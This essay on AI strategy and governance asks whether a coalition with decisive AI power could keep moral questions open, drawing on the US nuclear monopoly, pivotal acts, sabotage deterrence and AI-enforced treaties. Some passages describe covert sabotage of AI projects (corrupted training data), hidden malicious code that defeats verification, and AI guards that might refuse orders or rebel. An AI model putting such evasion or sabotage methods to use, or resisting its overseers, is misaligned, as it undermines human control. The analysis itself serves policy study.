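The United States had strong military reasons not to attack the Soviet Union while only it had atomic bombs. A study for the Joint Chiefs found in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. At the end of 1948, the Air Force had fewer than seventy bombs. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Red Army kept about 175 divisions.

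But a shortage of bombs can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack. By 1952 it had 841 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and it still held back. The shortage was also partly a result of restraint, since a government that intended to fight would have kept a larger army and probably put more effort into making bombs.

Moral and domestic limits are harder to assess. The American public was tired of war in 1945 and wanted the troops back, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950. Officials usually gave moral and practical objections together, and nobody offered Truman an easy attack that was certain to work. We therefore can't tell from the record whether moral objections alone would have prevented an attack.

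Poor intelligence restrained the US government because planners didn't know where many of the targets were and leaders didn't know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible information about Soviet progress could have become a reason for war. If so, the United States waited partly because it misjudged how much time it had.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) describes how the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, made American leaders see their nuclear superiority as something they were losing. It finds that preventive war had more support inside the government in the following years than historians had assumed. *NSC 68* expected the danger to become acute in 1954 and warned that delay would make even a military build-up riskier. In 1953 President Eisenhower, worried about the cost of endless deterrence, asked whether duty to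 future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

The United States responded to its shrinking military lead by arming. Military spending roughly tripled during the Korean War, and the country kept a large peacetime army and permanent alliances afterwards. The national emergency that Truman declared in December 1950 stayed in force until 1978. American leaders refused the most drastic irreversible step, but many of the measures they took instead lasted for decades.

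### Which restraints would the coalition share?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether people with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He thinks the United States could have done so by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy any other country's nuclear programme. It could also have traded its nuclear monopoly for a strong world government without vetoes. Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations hold back. Most states wouldn't risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain. People also follow moral rules, feel uncertain, fear being cut out by their own allies, and dislike the downsides of a takeover. Bostrom expects these considerations to restrain an artificial agent less. The coalition's AI does what people intend, so human hesitation would still matter.

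The military restraints, however, would be much weaker. The coalition can defeat any army it can find, and its AI might disarm a rival with few deaths. By Powell's condition, if war would destroy only 2% of what is at stake, a shift in power of just over two percentage points is enough to make attacking worthwhile for a declining power. A nearly bloodless operation would also weaken the moral objection, because much of what American officials found repugnant was killing millions of people by surprise.

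Better intelligence could increase or reduce the pressure to act early. The coalition would be less likely to overestimate how long its lead would last, as Groves did, so it would notice sooner when the lead was shrinking, but it would also see when a rival was doing nothing dangerous. Where it still couldn't see, as with hidden warheads or concealed loyalties in its own AI systems, it would be as uncertain as Truman was but far more able to act on its fears.

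Losing the lead might also harm the coalition more than losing the nuclear monopoly harmed the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly without giving Moscow the power to rule Americans. The coalition might expect a rival that overtook it in AI to gain that kind of power over its members.

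Of the restraints on the United States, moral scruples and the need to persuade other people are the most likely to restrain the coalition too. Their separate effects are also the hardest to measure.

### Preventive war against other rivals

The American nuclear monopoly is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against using its outcome as the main evidence. Even if nine in ten governments in that position would attack, one case of restraint would not be very surprising. Scholars also don't fully agree on why the United States held back. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American nuclear choices. The case does show that a state can hold such a monopoly for four years without starting a war to preserve it, and that intelligent people who sincerely wanted peace could argue for starting one.

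Rome treated Carthage very differently. It had defeated the city in 201 BC and restricted its forces, but Carthage grew rich again and some Roman senators came to fear it. In 149 BC Rome demanded that the Carthaginians give up their weapons. They did, and the Roman commanders then ordered them to abandon the city. The Carthaginians refused, and Rome destroyed Carthage three years later. Anyone the coalition asked to surrender a hidden warhead would have reason to fear that disarming would not protect them.

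Estimates of how often states fight preventive wars depend partly on what one counts. *Historical Trends on Preemption* disputes the common conclusion among political scientists that such wars are rare, and lists neglected examples. In several of these, such as Polish and French thinking about a war against Hitler, leaders only discussed an attack, so the examples show that states consider preventive war more often than they start one.

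Statistical studies find that the temptation has some effect. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) found that states are more likely to start conflicts when they expect power to shift against them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied attacks on nuclear programmes, and serious plans to attack them, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to target a country they had fought before, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests differed from theirs. The states in both studies had ordinary advantages, and none was as strong as the coalition would be.

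Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain in *Known Unknowns* (2014) why a large expected shift in power often doesn't lead to war. A country has to choose to arm, and the threat of attack should deter it if a stronger rival can see it arming and would find an attack worthwhile. War becomes likely when the stronger state can't tell whether the weaker one is arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

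A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this implies for the coalition. Suppose the stronger state loses 10 units by attacking and 40 by letting a hostile rival arm in secret. It should attack when it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is above 25%. If it loses only 1 unit by attacking, it should attack at anything above 2.5%. A coalition that attacked as soon as its suspicion reached 3% would be attacking innocent parties 97% of the time, if its estimates were accurate. Reducing the losses from an attack would therefore make mistaken attacks more common, though each would do less damage. Inspections would help by letting the coalition rely on deterrence, but only against rivals who believed it would leave them alone if they complied.

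### What victors build

States with a large lead can also use it to write the rules. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the winner of a major war knows its advantage will fade, so it wants institutions that will keep serving its interests. It needs weaker states to join them willingly, because ruling by force is expensive. To reassure those states that it won't dominate or abandon them, it accepts limits on its own power. Ikenberry expects this bargain to go furthest when the winner is far ahead and the states are democracies, since open politics makes their promises easier to believe.

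In 1815, after Napoleon's defeat, Britain returned many of the colonies it had captured and began consulting regularly with the other great powers. The great powers then avoided war with one another for nearly forty years, but their commitments were loose, which Ikenberry attributes partly to the number of autocracies among them. In 1919 President Wilson designed a League of Nations meant to bind everyone, but the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, so the strongest state never joined. After 1945 the United States went much further and tied itself to its allies through the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, trade agreements and NATO.

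The three cases fit the theory reasonably well, but they also fit other theories. Randall Schweller, in a 2001 review of the book, argued that the Soviet threat explains the later settlement better than American self-restraint does. The dates give each side some support. Governments founded the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations before the Cold War had properly begun, but the United States promised to defend western Europe only in 1949. In *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), Kyle Lascurettes argues that leading states have usually designed international rules to weaken or shut out whatever they feared most. The large lead, democracy and a common enemy were all strongest after 1945, so three settlements are too few to separate their effects.

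Ikenberry's bargain also depends on weaker states having something to withhold. The United States needed its allies' soldiers, bases and markets. A coalition with AI police and AI workers might need very little from anyone, so it would have less reason to accept limits in exchange for consent. If it expected to decline, it would still have the other motive for the bargain, to fix favourable rules while it could.

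The UN Security Council shows how long such rules can last. In 1945 the five leading victors received permanent seats and a veto. The founders also required all five to ratify any amendment to the Charter, so any one of them can block a change that most governments support. The following year Baruch tried to suspend the veto for atomic matters and failed. The same five seats still carry the veto more than eighty years later, although Britain and France have lost most of their empires and India, with about 1.4 billion people, has no permanent seat.

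## Can an actor hold decisive power and still keep fundamental questions open?

The Security Council's rules fix which countries hold a veto, but little else about those countries. Since 1945 the Soviet Union has broken up, France has adopted two new constitutions, and a different government has taken over China's seat. The coalition hopes to do something similar over its century, settling who keeps the peace while leaving people free to change their minds about everything else. Several writers on AI think this is possible, while others think that holding so much power would settle many of the other questions too.

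### Securing first and deciding later

An institution can resist some causes of change and yield to others. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that people who are very unsure about the long-term future might want to leave it to later generations, and might therefore create conditions for deliberation that only the results of the deliberation could change. For example, a vote would change the institutions they set up, but a coup, a bribe or a forged order would not. The three researchers add that some stability may be necessary to keep anyone from permanently imposing bad values later.

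MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a passage quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". If nobody limited competition between societies, the ideologies that produced the most military power would eventually suppress the rest. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill compared the aim to the American Constitutional Convention, which in his view fixed a process of deliberation and left room for experiment.

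The coalition could also spend the century providing things people want whatever their other goals. MacAskill's Forethought essay *Viatopia* calls these "societal primary goods", adapting a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Most of these seem uncontroversial, though someone who thinks people should live simply and leave most of nature alone wouldn't regard abundance as neutral.

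Security should also be affordable. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that a society with AGI could be extremely rich, so it could pay for stability without anyone giving up a comfortable life. If people value income logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, a thousandfold rise in income is worth nearly 700 times what they would lose by spending 1% of it on security. But security can harm the coalition in ways that its price doesn't reflect. For example, a network of microphones can be very cheap and still stop people from speaking freely.

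The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed "decoupling deliberation from competition" as a way to secure resources without first deciding what they are for. Competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Deliberation means working out what one wants, learning from other people and resolving disagreements with them. The two are hard to separate at present because decades of competing change people. With aligned AI, two rivals could each have AI systems earn money and guard against attack for them while they took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. Each would then tell their AI systems how to use the resources they had gathered.

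The coalition has already won, so it comes to this plan late. Alice and Bob would have liked to promise each other respect before either knew who would end up stronger, but Christiano notes that they lose this chance once they see the result. He suggests one remedy, which he admits is weird, in which the winner divides resources according to a careful prediction of what both would have agreed to before they knew the result. A coalition that did this would probably give its former rivals a large share, but the rivals would have to trust the coalition's own AI to make the prediction.

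Christiano also worries about losing competition as a check on bad thinking. A community that reasons badly normally loses influence, but under full decoupling it would keep its resources however badly it reasoned. He has guessed that failures of deliberation might forfeit about 20% of the future's potential value, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Wei Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%, because good standards of argument may have spread largely through conquest and rivalry and could decay without them. Both figures are guesses, but even a 20% loss would matter to a coalition that had just ended most of the world's competition.

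### One act, then reflection

Some alignment researchers favour a more abrupt version, usually called a pivotal act. A group with safe and powerful AI would forcibly stop every other AGI project, for instance by destroying the chips they run on, and then do as little else as possible. It would leave all the larger questions to some process that allowed for moral growth. Supporters agree that a small group shouldn't impose its own opinions, and point out how bad it would have been if the Romans had made their morals permanent. They also expect anyone careful enough to build such an AI safely to understand this. The coalition means well and controls its AI, so it is about the best candidate they could hope for.

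A single act would probably not be enough. If a determined rival could replace its chips in three years, the coalition would have to destroy them more than thirty times in a century or keep inspectors in place throughout. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that, if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then set up elaborate global monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

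Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. He predicts that other laboratories will learn of the plan, partly from staff who change jobs, and race harder because they fear for their property and even their lives. Within the group, a new employee who disagrees will look like a possible traitor. Once the group has the technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, which makes rash decisions likely. Critch doesn't test these predictions against cases, but they fit the theory of commitment problems.

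Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI quickly, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it by themselves. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that several states and companies could each supply part of a shared defence, including much more secure networks and devices that disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that somebody would still have to monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused. He thought the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. Critch is probably right that many institutions working openly would alarm rivals less, but they would have to do about as much monitoring.

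Most of the harm Critch describes would happen before the coalition won, but some of it would last. The people the coalition then invited to join a century of open-minded debate would include those whose laboratories it had sabotaged.

### What it would take to prevent irreversible change

Hanson rejects the long reflection because irreversible change is so common. Large numbers of people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No one decided that most of humanity should live in cities, for example, but it would be very hard to move everyone back to the countryside. Hanson argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require coordination that amounts to a world government, much stronger and more intrusive than what is needed to prevent a few disasters such as nuclear wars or pandemics.

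Hanson also expects people to get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could keep it going forever. The founders' veto would give any single founder that power. Some of his readers replied that life changed slowly for most of human history, so people may be better suited to a static century than he supposes. If so, the century would be easier to bear, but it would also be more likely that nobody would want to end it.

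His argument works best against an actor that tries to stop all irreversible change. The coalition promised only to make no permanent decisions, so it could still let cities, languages and religions change. But some open questions might then be settled without anyone deciding them. If a group starts as a tenth of the population and grows by 3% a year while everyone else grows by 1%, it will make up about 44% after a century. Its opinions about which beings matter could prevail through numbers alone. MacAskill has suggested international norms to stop any single country from becoming too populous, but enforcing them would mean regulating births and migration, and perhaps the copying of digital people.

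In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson replies that any central power able to limit competition in this way is itself likely to lead to fixed values, and that MacAskill overlooks this risk in his own proposals. The coalition therefore has to choose which kinds of change to prevent, and each kind it adds to the list brings it closer to the government Hanson fears. A short list seems safer, because people can still organise against society's drift towards an answer they don't prefer, but would find it much harder to organise against a government that managed all social change.

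### Thinking without equals

MacAskill told Wiblin that the struggle for supreme power tends to select terrible people, as the careers of Stalin, Hitler and Mao suggest. The coalition's good intentions address that worry but not his other one, that rulers without opponents seldom reconsider their values. Wiblin added that even people who become rich or respected stop getting the disagreement that once improved their ideas. The coalition's members can challenge one another as long as they remain roughly equal in power.

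Isolation would matter less if good arguments reliably changed people's minds. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called moral argument a "weak force" on what people believe, and said the long reflection is meant to let that force guide society before anyone takes drastic action. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has ever done much to change values. If either is right, even slight pressure from the coalition, perhaps through its AI advisers, could outweigh the arguments. MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI systems. A handful of people at AI companies now determine the character of those systems, but during the reflection the coalition would determine it. If the advisers won over one in 200 of the remaining undecided people each year, they would win over about 39% of those initially undecided in a century.

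Secrecy would limit the debate further. The coalition can't publish instructions for making a pathogen or reveal where it is looking for warheads, and it has to hide its loyalty tests from the AI systems that take them. People debating whether to end the inspections would therefore lack some of the evidence on whether anything was left to find, and people debating whether AI systems can suffer would lack some of the best evidence about what happens inside those systems. A panel with access to the secrets could report to the public, but most people would have to take its word.

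### Opponents of the debate itself

Some people will want to take part in the reflection in order to end it. For example, a movement might believe that its scripture has already answered every moral question, and plan to silence everyone else once it has the votes. Karl Popper called this problem the paradox of tolerance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates the intolerant without limit, they may destroy both the society and its tolerance.

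Popper thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as people could answer them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to use force because an intolerant movement might refuse to argue and might teach its followers to answer arguments with violence. Rawls was more cautious in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He would restrict an intolerant group's freedom only when the tolerant sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

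Under these conditions, a dominant coalition would rarely be entitled to suppress a movement. Nobody could overthrow it by force, so it could safely tolerate almost everyone. A small group might still be able to kill millions of people with a pathogen, but the coalition would then have to stop the group because of the pathogen, whatever the group's opinions. Decisive power should therefore make it easier to allow free debate, though a movement that could win peacefully remains the difficult case.

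That case matters because people need a peaceful way to replace the coalition's leaders. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) argued that political theory should ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who ought to rule. He thought even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and so of their rights and duties. The coalition fails Popper's test if nobody can remove its leaders. It could pass, even though no outside party could defeat it, by letting a majority dismiss its leaders and by building AI forces that obey whoever wins the vote.

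Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* points out that Popper's definition doesn't help when voters remove the people who believe in democracy. The coalition's leaders would fear losing an election to the scripture movement. Popper thought no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. The coalition could put that one rule into its enforcement system and leave the rest to voters. It would still have to define a fair election in advance, but would no longer have to decide which movements were fit to govern.

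### Five questions

The coalition can't fully keep its promise to leave fundamental questions open, because holding power settles some of them at once. Others stay open unless a particular security measure closes them.

| Question | What holding power settles | What security measures could settle | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May rival orders exist? | Nobody else may have an independent military power | Which social experiments count as threats | Local laws, economies and customs |
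| Who takes part in the reflection? | Who organises it | Whom secrecy and suspicion exclude | Whom to admit later |
| May groups leave? | Nothing directly | Whether anyone leaves during the century | Whether people may leave afterwards |
| Do AI systems have moral or legal standing? | Nothing directly | Whether AI guards may refuse to work | Their eventual legal status |
| What is a good life? | Very little | Whether people may alter their minds permanently | Most of the question |

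A dominant actor rules out rival orders by being dominant. Someone who thinks no authority should be able to overrule all the others can argue for that view during the century, but can't live in a world without such an authority. The coalition could reverse this by giving up its power in year 100, but it would have a good reason to refuse if dangerous weapons were still easy to make.

Outside military matters, the coalition could let societies differ a great deal. Christiano suggests that states could safely compete to be good places to live, which would restore some of the discipline that the coalition's victory removed. Hard cases would remain, such as a society that wanted to run a million digital minds in conditions that would be torture for a human.

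The coalition will also have trouble deciding who may take part. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* that most new beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks moral progress may depend on new minds that start without their elders' opinions. Giving every new being an equal voice could let whoever made the most copies win the argument, but giving them none would mean deciding that they count for less. The coalition could compromise by giving each founding community a fixed share of the votes, however many members it added. That would remove the incentive to make copies, but it would favour the communities that existed when the coalition won.

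The coalition can hold power on Earth without keeping people there, so the question of leaving stays open unless the coalition bans departures. Humanity could reverse a ban later, but someone who wants to leave in year 5 and dies in year 80 with the ban still in force has lost the choice for good. People who can't leave also have less influence over how their rulers treat them. The coalition could restore some of that influence by letting groups move to self-governing habitats near the Sun that accept inspection, which would be much less dangerous than letting them go to other stars.

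The coalition's interests would distort its judgement most on the question of AI systems' standing. Its security depends on enormous numbers of AI guards that never refuse an order. If the reflection led in year 30 to the conclusion that those guards had a right to quit, the coalition could lose most of its police force by agreeing. It could call the question open and still find a reason to reject every argument on one side.

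MacAskill has proposed measures that would help, though mainly to make misaligned AI less likely to rebel. They include welfare standards for AI systems, an income they can spend as they like, and promises of resources later. The coalition could pay wages into a fund for its AI guards and release the money if the reflection concluded that they deserved it. But an AI system often can't tell a real offer from a test, so MacAskill also suggests an "honesty string", a phrase that a company commits never to use deceptively. The coalition would have to keep that phrase out of its loyalty tests. Even a generous fund couldn't undo a century of suffering, so the coalition should also minimize its use of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

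The question of what makes a life good is the easiest to leave open, because people can live in many ways without threatening anyone's security. The main threat to keeping it open is technology that would let people make their own beliefs and attitudes permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt, and communities that press their members to adopt an unshakeable hatred of forbidden views. If 2% of the people who could still change their minds gave up that ability each year, only about 13% of people would still have it after a century.

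The coalition could forbid permanent changes of this kind until the reflection ended. Christiano leans towards some paternalistic limits on binding commitments that AI makes possible. The ban would not be neutral, because some people believe a life of unshakeable faith is best. It still seems justified, since the coalition can lift a ban later but may never be able to restore someone's capacity for doubt.

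### Signs of real openness

An outsider trying to judge in year 20 whether the coalition was keeping its word would learn very little from its promises. Suppose the outsider initially thinks the coalition is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If all sincere coalitions and 95% of insincere ones would promise openness, hearing the promise should raise the probability of sincerity only from 50% to about 51%. If 80% of sincere coalitions but only 10% of insincere ones would hold a binding vote on dismissing their leaders, seeing such a vote should raise it from 50% to about 89%.

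Public approval isn't much better evidence than a promise. MacAskill expects that in a dictatorship after AGI most people would support the ruler, because somebody would have designed them to. Such a regime wouldn't need surveillance or a large police force, so the absence of these wouldn't show that people were free either.

Independent forecasts would be more useful because they could show how much was still undecided. If forecasters assign the possible answers to a question probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of open answers is

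N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

With twenty possible forms of world government, N is 20 if all are equally likely, but about 2.1 if two of them have a 49% chance each. The coalition could publish N every year for each of the five questions. It could also ask forecasters how much N would rise if it withdrew a given security measure, which would help identify the measures that were closing a question.

A fall in N could also mean that the reflection was working. To find out, the coalition could let several groups deliberate without contact with one another or its AI advisers. If the isolated groups reached the same conclusion as everyone else, the arguments probably persuaded them, though they might all share a human bias. If agreement appeared only among people who used the coalition's advisers, the advisers would be the more likely cause.

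Outsiders could also check whether the coalition had ever lost a dispute. During the first twenty years, an assembly or court should have ordered it to do something it considered unsafe, such as publishing secret evidence or closing part of the surveillance network, and the coalition should have obeyed while it still had the power to refuse. If that had never happened, its critics might have been wrong every time, but more likely the coalition had been choosing which disputes they could win.

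## Would sharing power reduce the pressure to commit early?

A coalition with the power to refuse a court's orders can obey them this year and stop next year. Outsiders would have less to fear if they kept some power of their own, and the coalition would then face fewer frightened enemies. It could admit its rivals as members, promise them a share of what it gains, or accept a world in which nobody becomes dominant.

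### Bringing rivals into the project

In the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that several countries build superintelligence together, even if only the United States and a handful of allies take part. Members would have less reason to fear one another's victory. He thinks a project that includes China looks extremely unlikely at present, but notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars. Smaller allies would have something to bargain with, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. Their leverage would probably shrink once AI could build the same factories elsewhere, so they should insist on their voting rights early. (Intelsat's founders made joining easier by keeping the first terms temporary.)

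MacAskill warns that a single project could become one extremely powerful entity, which would make autocracy more likely. He therefore prefers projects that spread power, for example among several companies in the leading country or among a balanced group of democracies.

A rival who joins the coalition is no longer an outside enemy but could still defect. Suppose there are five members, each with an independent 2% chance per year of trying to seize the AI. If any one of them could succeed alone, the yearly chance of a seizure would be almost 10%, far above the 1.2% at which committing immediately was the better choice in the earlier worked example. If a seizure took three members acting in the same year, the chance would be about one in 13,000. The true figure would be higher because members can plot together, but requiring several members to consent would still reduce the risk a great deal.

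Such checks do less to stop leaks. One member can copy a model for a friend outside the coalition, and each new member brings more staff and more spies. The coalition could divide the model's weights so that no member held a complete copy, but this wouldn't stop a member who expected to lose influence from trying to make its preferred rules permanent while it still had the votes.

### Offering rivals a share

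The coalition could instead leave its rivals outside and promise them part of the gains. MacAskill imagines the United States promising China a share of power and wealth after superintelligence, along with respect for its sovereignty, if China lets the United States go through the most dangerous stage of AI development alone. He argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

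A guaranteed 80% of the pie and an 80% chance of the whole pie give the same share on average, so the argument for sharing depends on each extra slice being worth less than the one before. Suppose the whole pie would multiply a country's income by a million, a loser would stay at its present income, and every doubling of income is worth the same. The guaranteed share is then worth 19.6 doublings, while the gamble is worth 15.9 on average. A country with these preferences should accept any guaranteed share above about 6%.

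People seem to value wealth in roughly this way, but Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this aspect of present human psychology could change. A totalist who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people would value the last galaxy as much as the first, and would see no advantage in the sure 80%. The coalition may include people with this view.

The rival also has to decide whether to believe the offer. Suppose its government values being overthrown at 0, its present position at 50, the promised share at 90 and winning everything at 100. If its alternative is a race it has a 20% chance of winning, it should accept when it thinks the coalition is more than 22% likely to keep its word. But it might be able to sabotage the coalition's project and preserve its present position, in which case it needs more confidence in the coalition's promise. That likelihood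 would have to be above 33% if sabotage has a 60% chance of working, and above 56% if sabotage is certain to work.

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before becoming dominant that would bind it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work. One possible exception is to train American AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. The United States might not want to restrict itself that much, and China would have to inspect the systems before it could rely on the safeguard.

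Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators for countries to back environmental treaties with large deposits, which they would lose if they cheated. Such deposits could also secure a peace treaty between equals. They wouldn't work for the coalition after its victory, because it would have power over every bank and court.

It is some reassurance that the coalition would gain little by breaking its promise. Under the same assumptions about wealth, taking the rival's fifth of the world's resources would gain it only about a third of a doubling. The coalition would be more likely to cheat out of fear that the rival might one day use those resources against it. The rival therefore has the strongest reason to believe an offer that leaves it able to hurt the coalition if the coalition cheats, such as one that gives the rival its own chips and AI systems in advance. But a coalition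 that made this offer would no longer be dominant.

### Sabotage as a standing threat

States might also prevent anyone from becoming dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rivals to disable the AI project of any state that bids for dominance, for fear that the state will either succeed or lose control of the AI. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

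A rival would start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to corrupt training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

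Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, but that states must work to keep it stable. They want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. The United States left that treaty in 2002.

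Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70% likely, in Delaney's estimate), China would have to attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage stops one country from developing superintelligence alone.

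One reason for doubt is that a bid for dominance may be hard to recognise. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. A breakthrough in algorithms could also catch them unprepared. Delaney's partial reply is that vague limits can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

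MacAskill is more hopeful about detection. He thinks spies would very probably discover a country that secretly sped up, so the two sides would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier. But the spies have to discover the cheating before it succeeds. If they have a 15% chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have an 86% chance of catching one that needs a year but only a 39% chance of catching one that needs three months. Deterrence would therefore be weakest when AI was improving fastest, because a secret project would need less time to succeed.

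Even a successful standoff would be a poor setting for a century of reflection, because a small yearly risk of major war would add up. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They see it partly as leverage, since a state that can threaten sabotage can demand inspections. They suggest an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied.

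### Treaties that AI enforces

Inspections could lead to a much stronger agreement. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill extends the idea of an AI-enforced constitution to a treaty between two countries, which all of their military and police AI systems would obey. Each country would verify the other's systems by inspecting their internal workings, which he thinks future research could make possible in principle. This would solve the commitment problem because if one country grew stronger and wanted to break its promise, its own forces would refuse to help.

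The two countries would first have to list all their robots, chips and factories, then check that each system ran the approved model. Suppose inspectors open 1,000 drones at random from a fleet of 100,000. If 1,000 drones in the fleet secretly carry other orders, the inspectors will almost certainly find one, but if only ten do, the chance of finding one is about 10%. Random checks would still be good enough for drones, because ten drones can't conquer a country. Ten hidden copies of a superintelligent AI would be more worrying. Random checks also can't find anything in a factory that was left off the list.

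The inspectors' own tools might also be compromised. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, and cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest as a warning. Contestants hide malicious code in innocent-looking software, and that year they had to write a program for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning entry changed how much of a measurement the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have received credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping the real ones. AI reviewers might catch such a trick, but AI saboteurs could also invent better ones.

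If the verification worked, the treaty could last as long as the machines that enforced it, and neither government could leave on its own. That would solve the signatories' commitment problem, but it would also fix who holds power, because the two governments would be protected from each other and perhaps from their own citizens, who couldn't change the treaty their police obeyed. Countries that hadn't signed would have no vote on it either.

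MacAskill thinks some of these treaties would benefit both sides but adds that they needn't last indefinitely. An expiry date would limit the lock-in, but if one side expected to be much stronger when the treaty lapsed, the other would again have reason to act before then. The two sides could reduce this pressure by negotiating each renewal many years in advance and limiting how far their military strength could diverge while the treaty was in force.

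### If nobody can steer

A balance of power would prevent any one actor from settling the questions the coalition has left open, but competition between actors might determine the answers. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which rivalry takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Most of them would probably have opposed this, but nobody could have organized a collective decision to prevent it.

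Assadi thinks humanity could avoid such a future in three ways. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm, several powers could coordinate well enough to do the same, or defence could become so strong that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If none of these happens, Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could choose the future. This gives a minimum probability:

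P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With invented values of 60%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 18%. To get it below 1%, someone equally confident about all three would have to think each at least 78% likely to arrive if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers. Human extinction or an AI takeover could come first.

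Competition doesn't control everything even now. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although this probably makes their economies less competitive. Rich societies can make such choices, but they might not be able to if digital minds copied themselves until resources ran short. A population of digital minds that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, so resources could run short well within the coalition's century. If the minds that cared only about work outcompeted the rest, nobody would have decided which kinds of mind should exist.

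People can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along by one spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. It presumably helped that anyone due at a good spot would immediately notice an intruder. No one is similarly placed to notice secret AI training.

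### Defence on a very large scale

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, is more hopeful that rivals could become safe without one of them winning. In the Substack essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler predicts that AI will let countries design and build complex systems extremely quickly. They could then deploy defensive equipment in far greater numbers than any rival's offensive weapons, and verify what the others were deploying. This wouldn't require defence to be inherently easier than attack.

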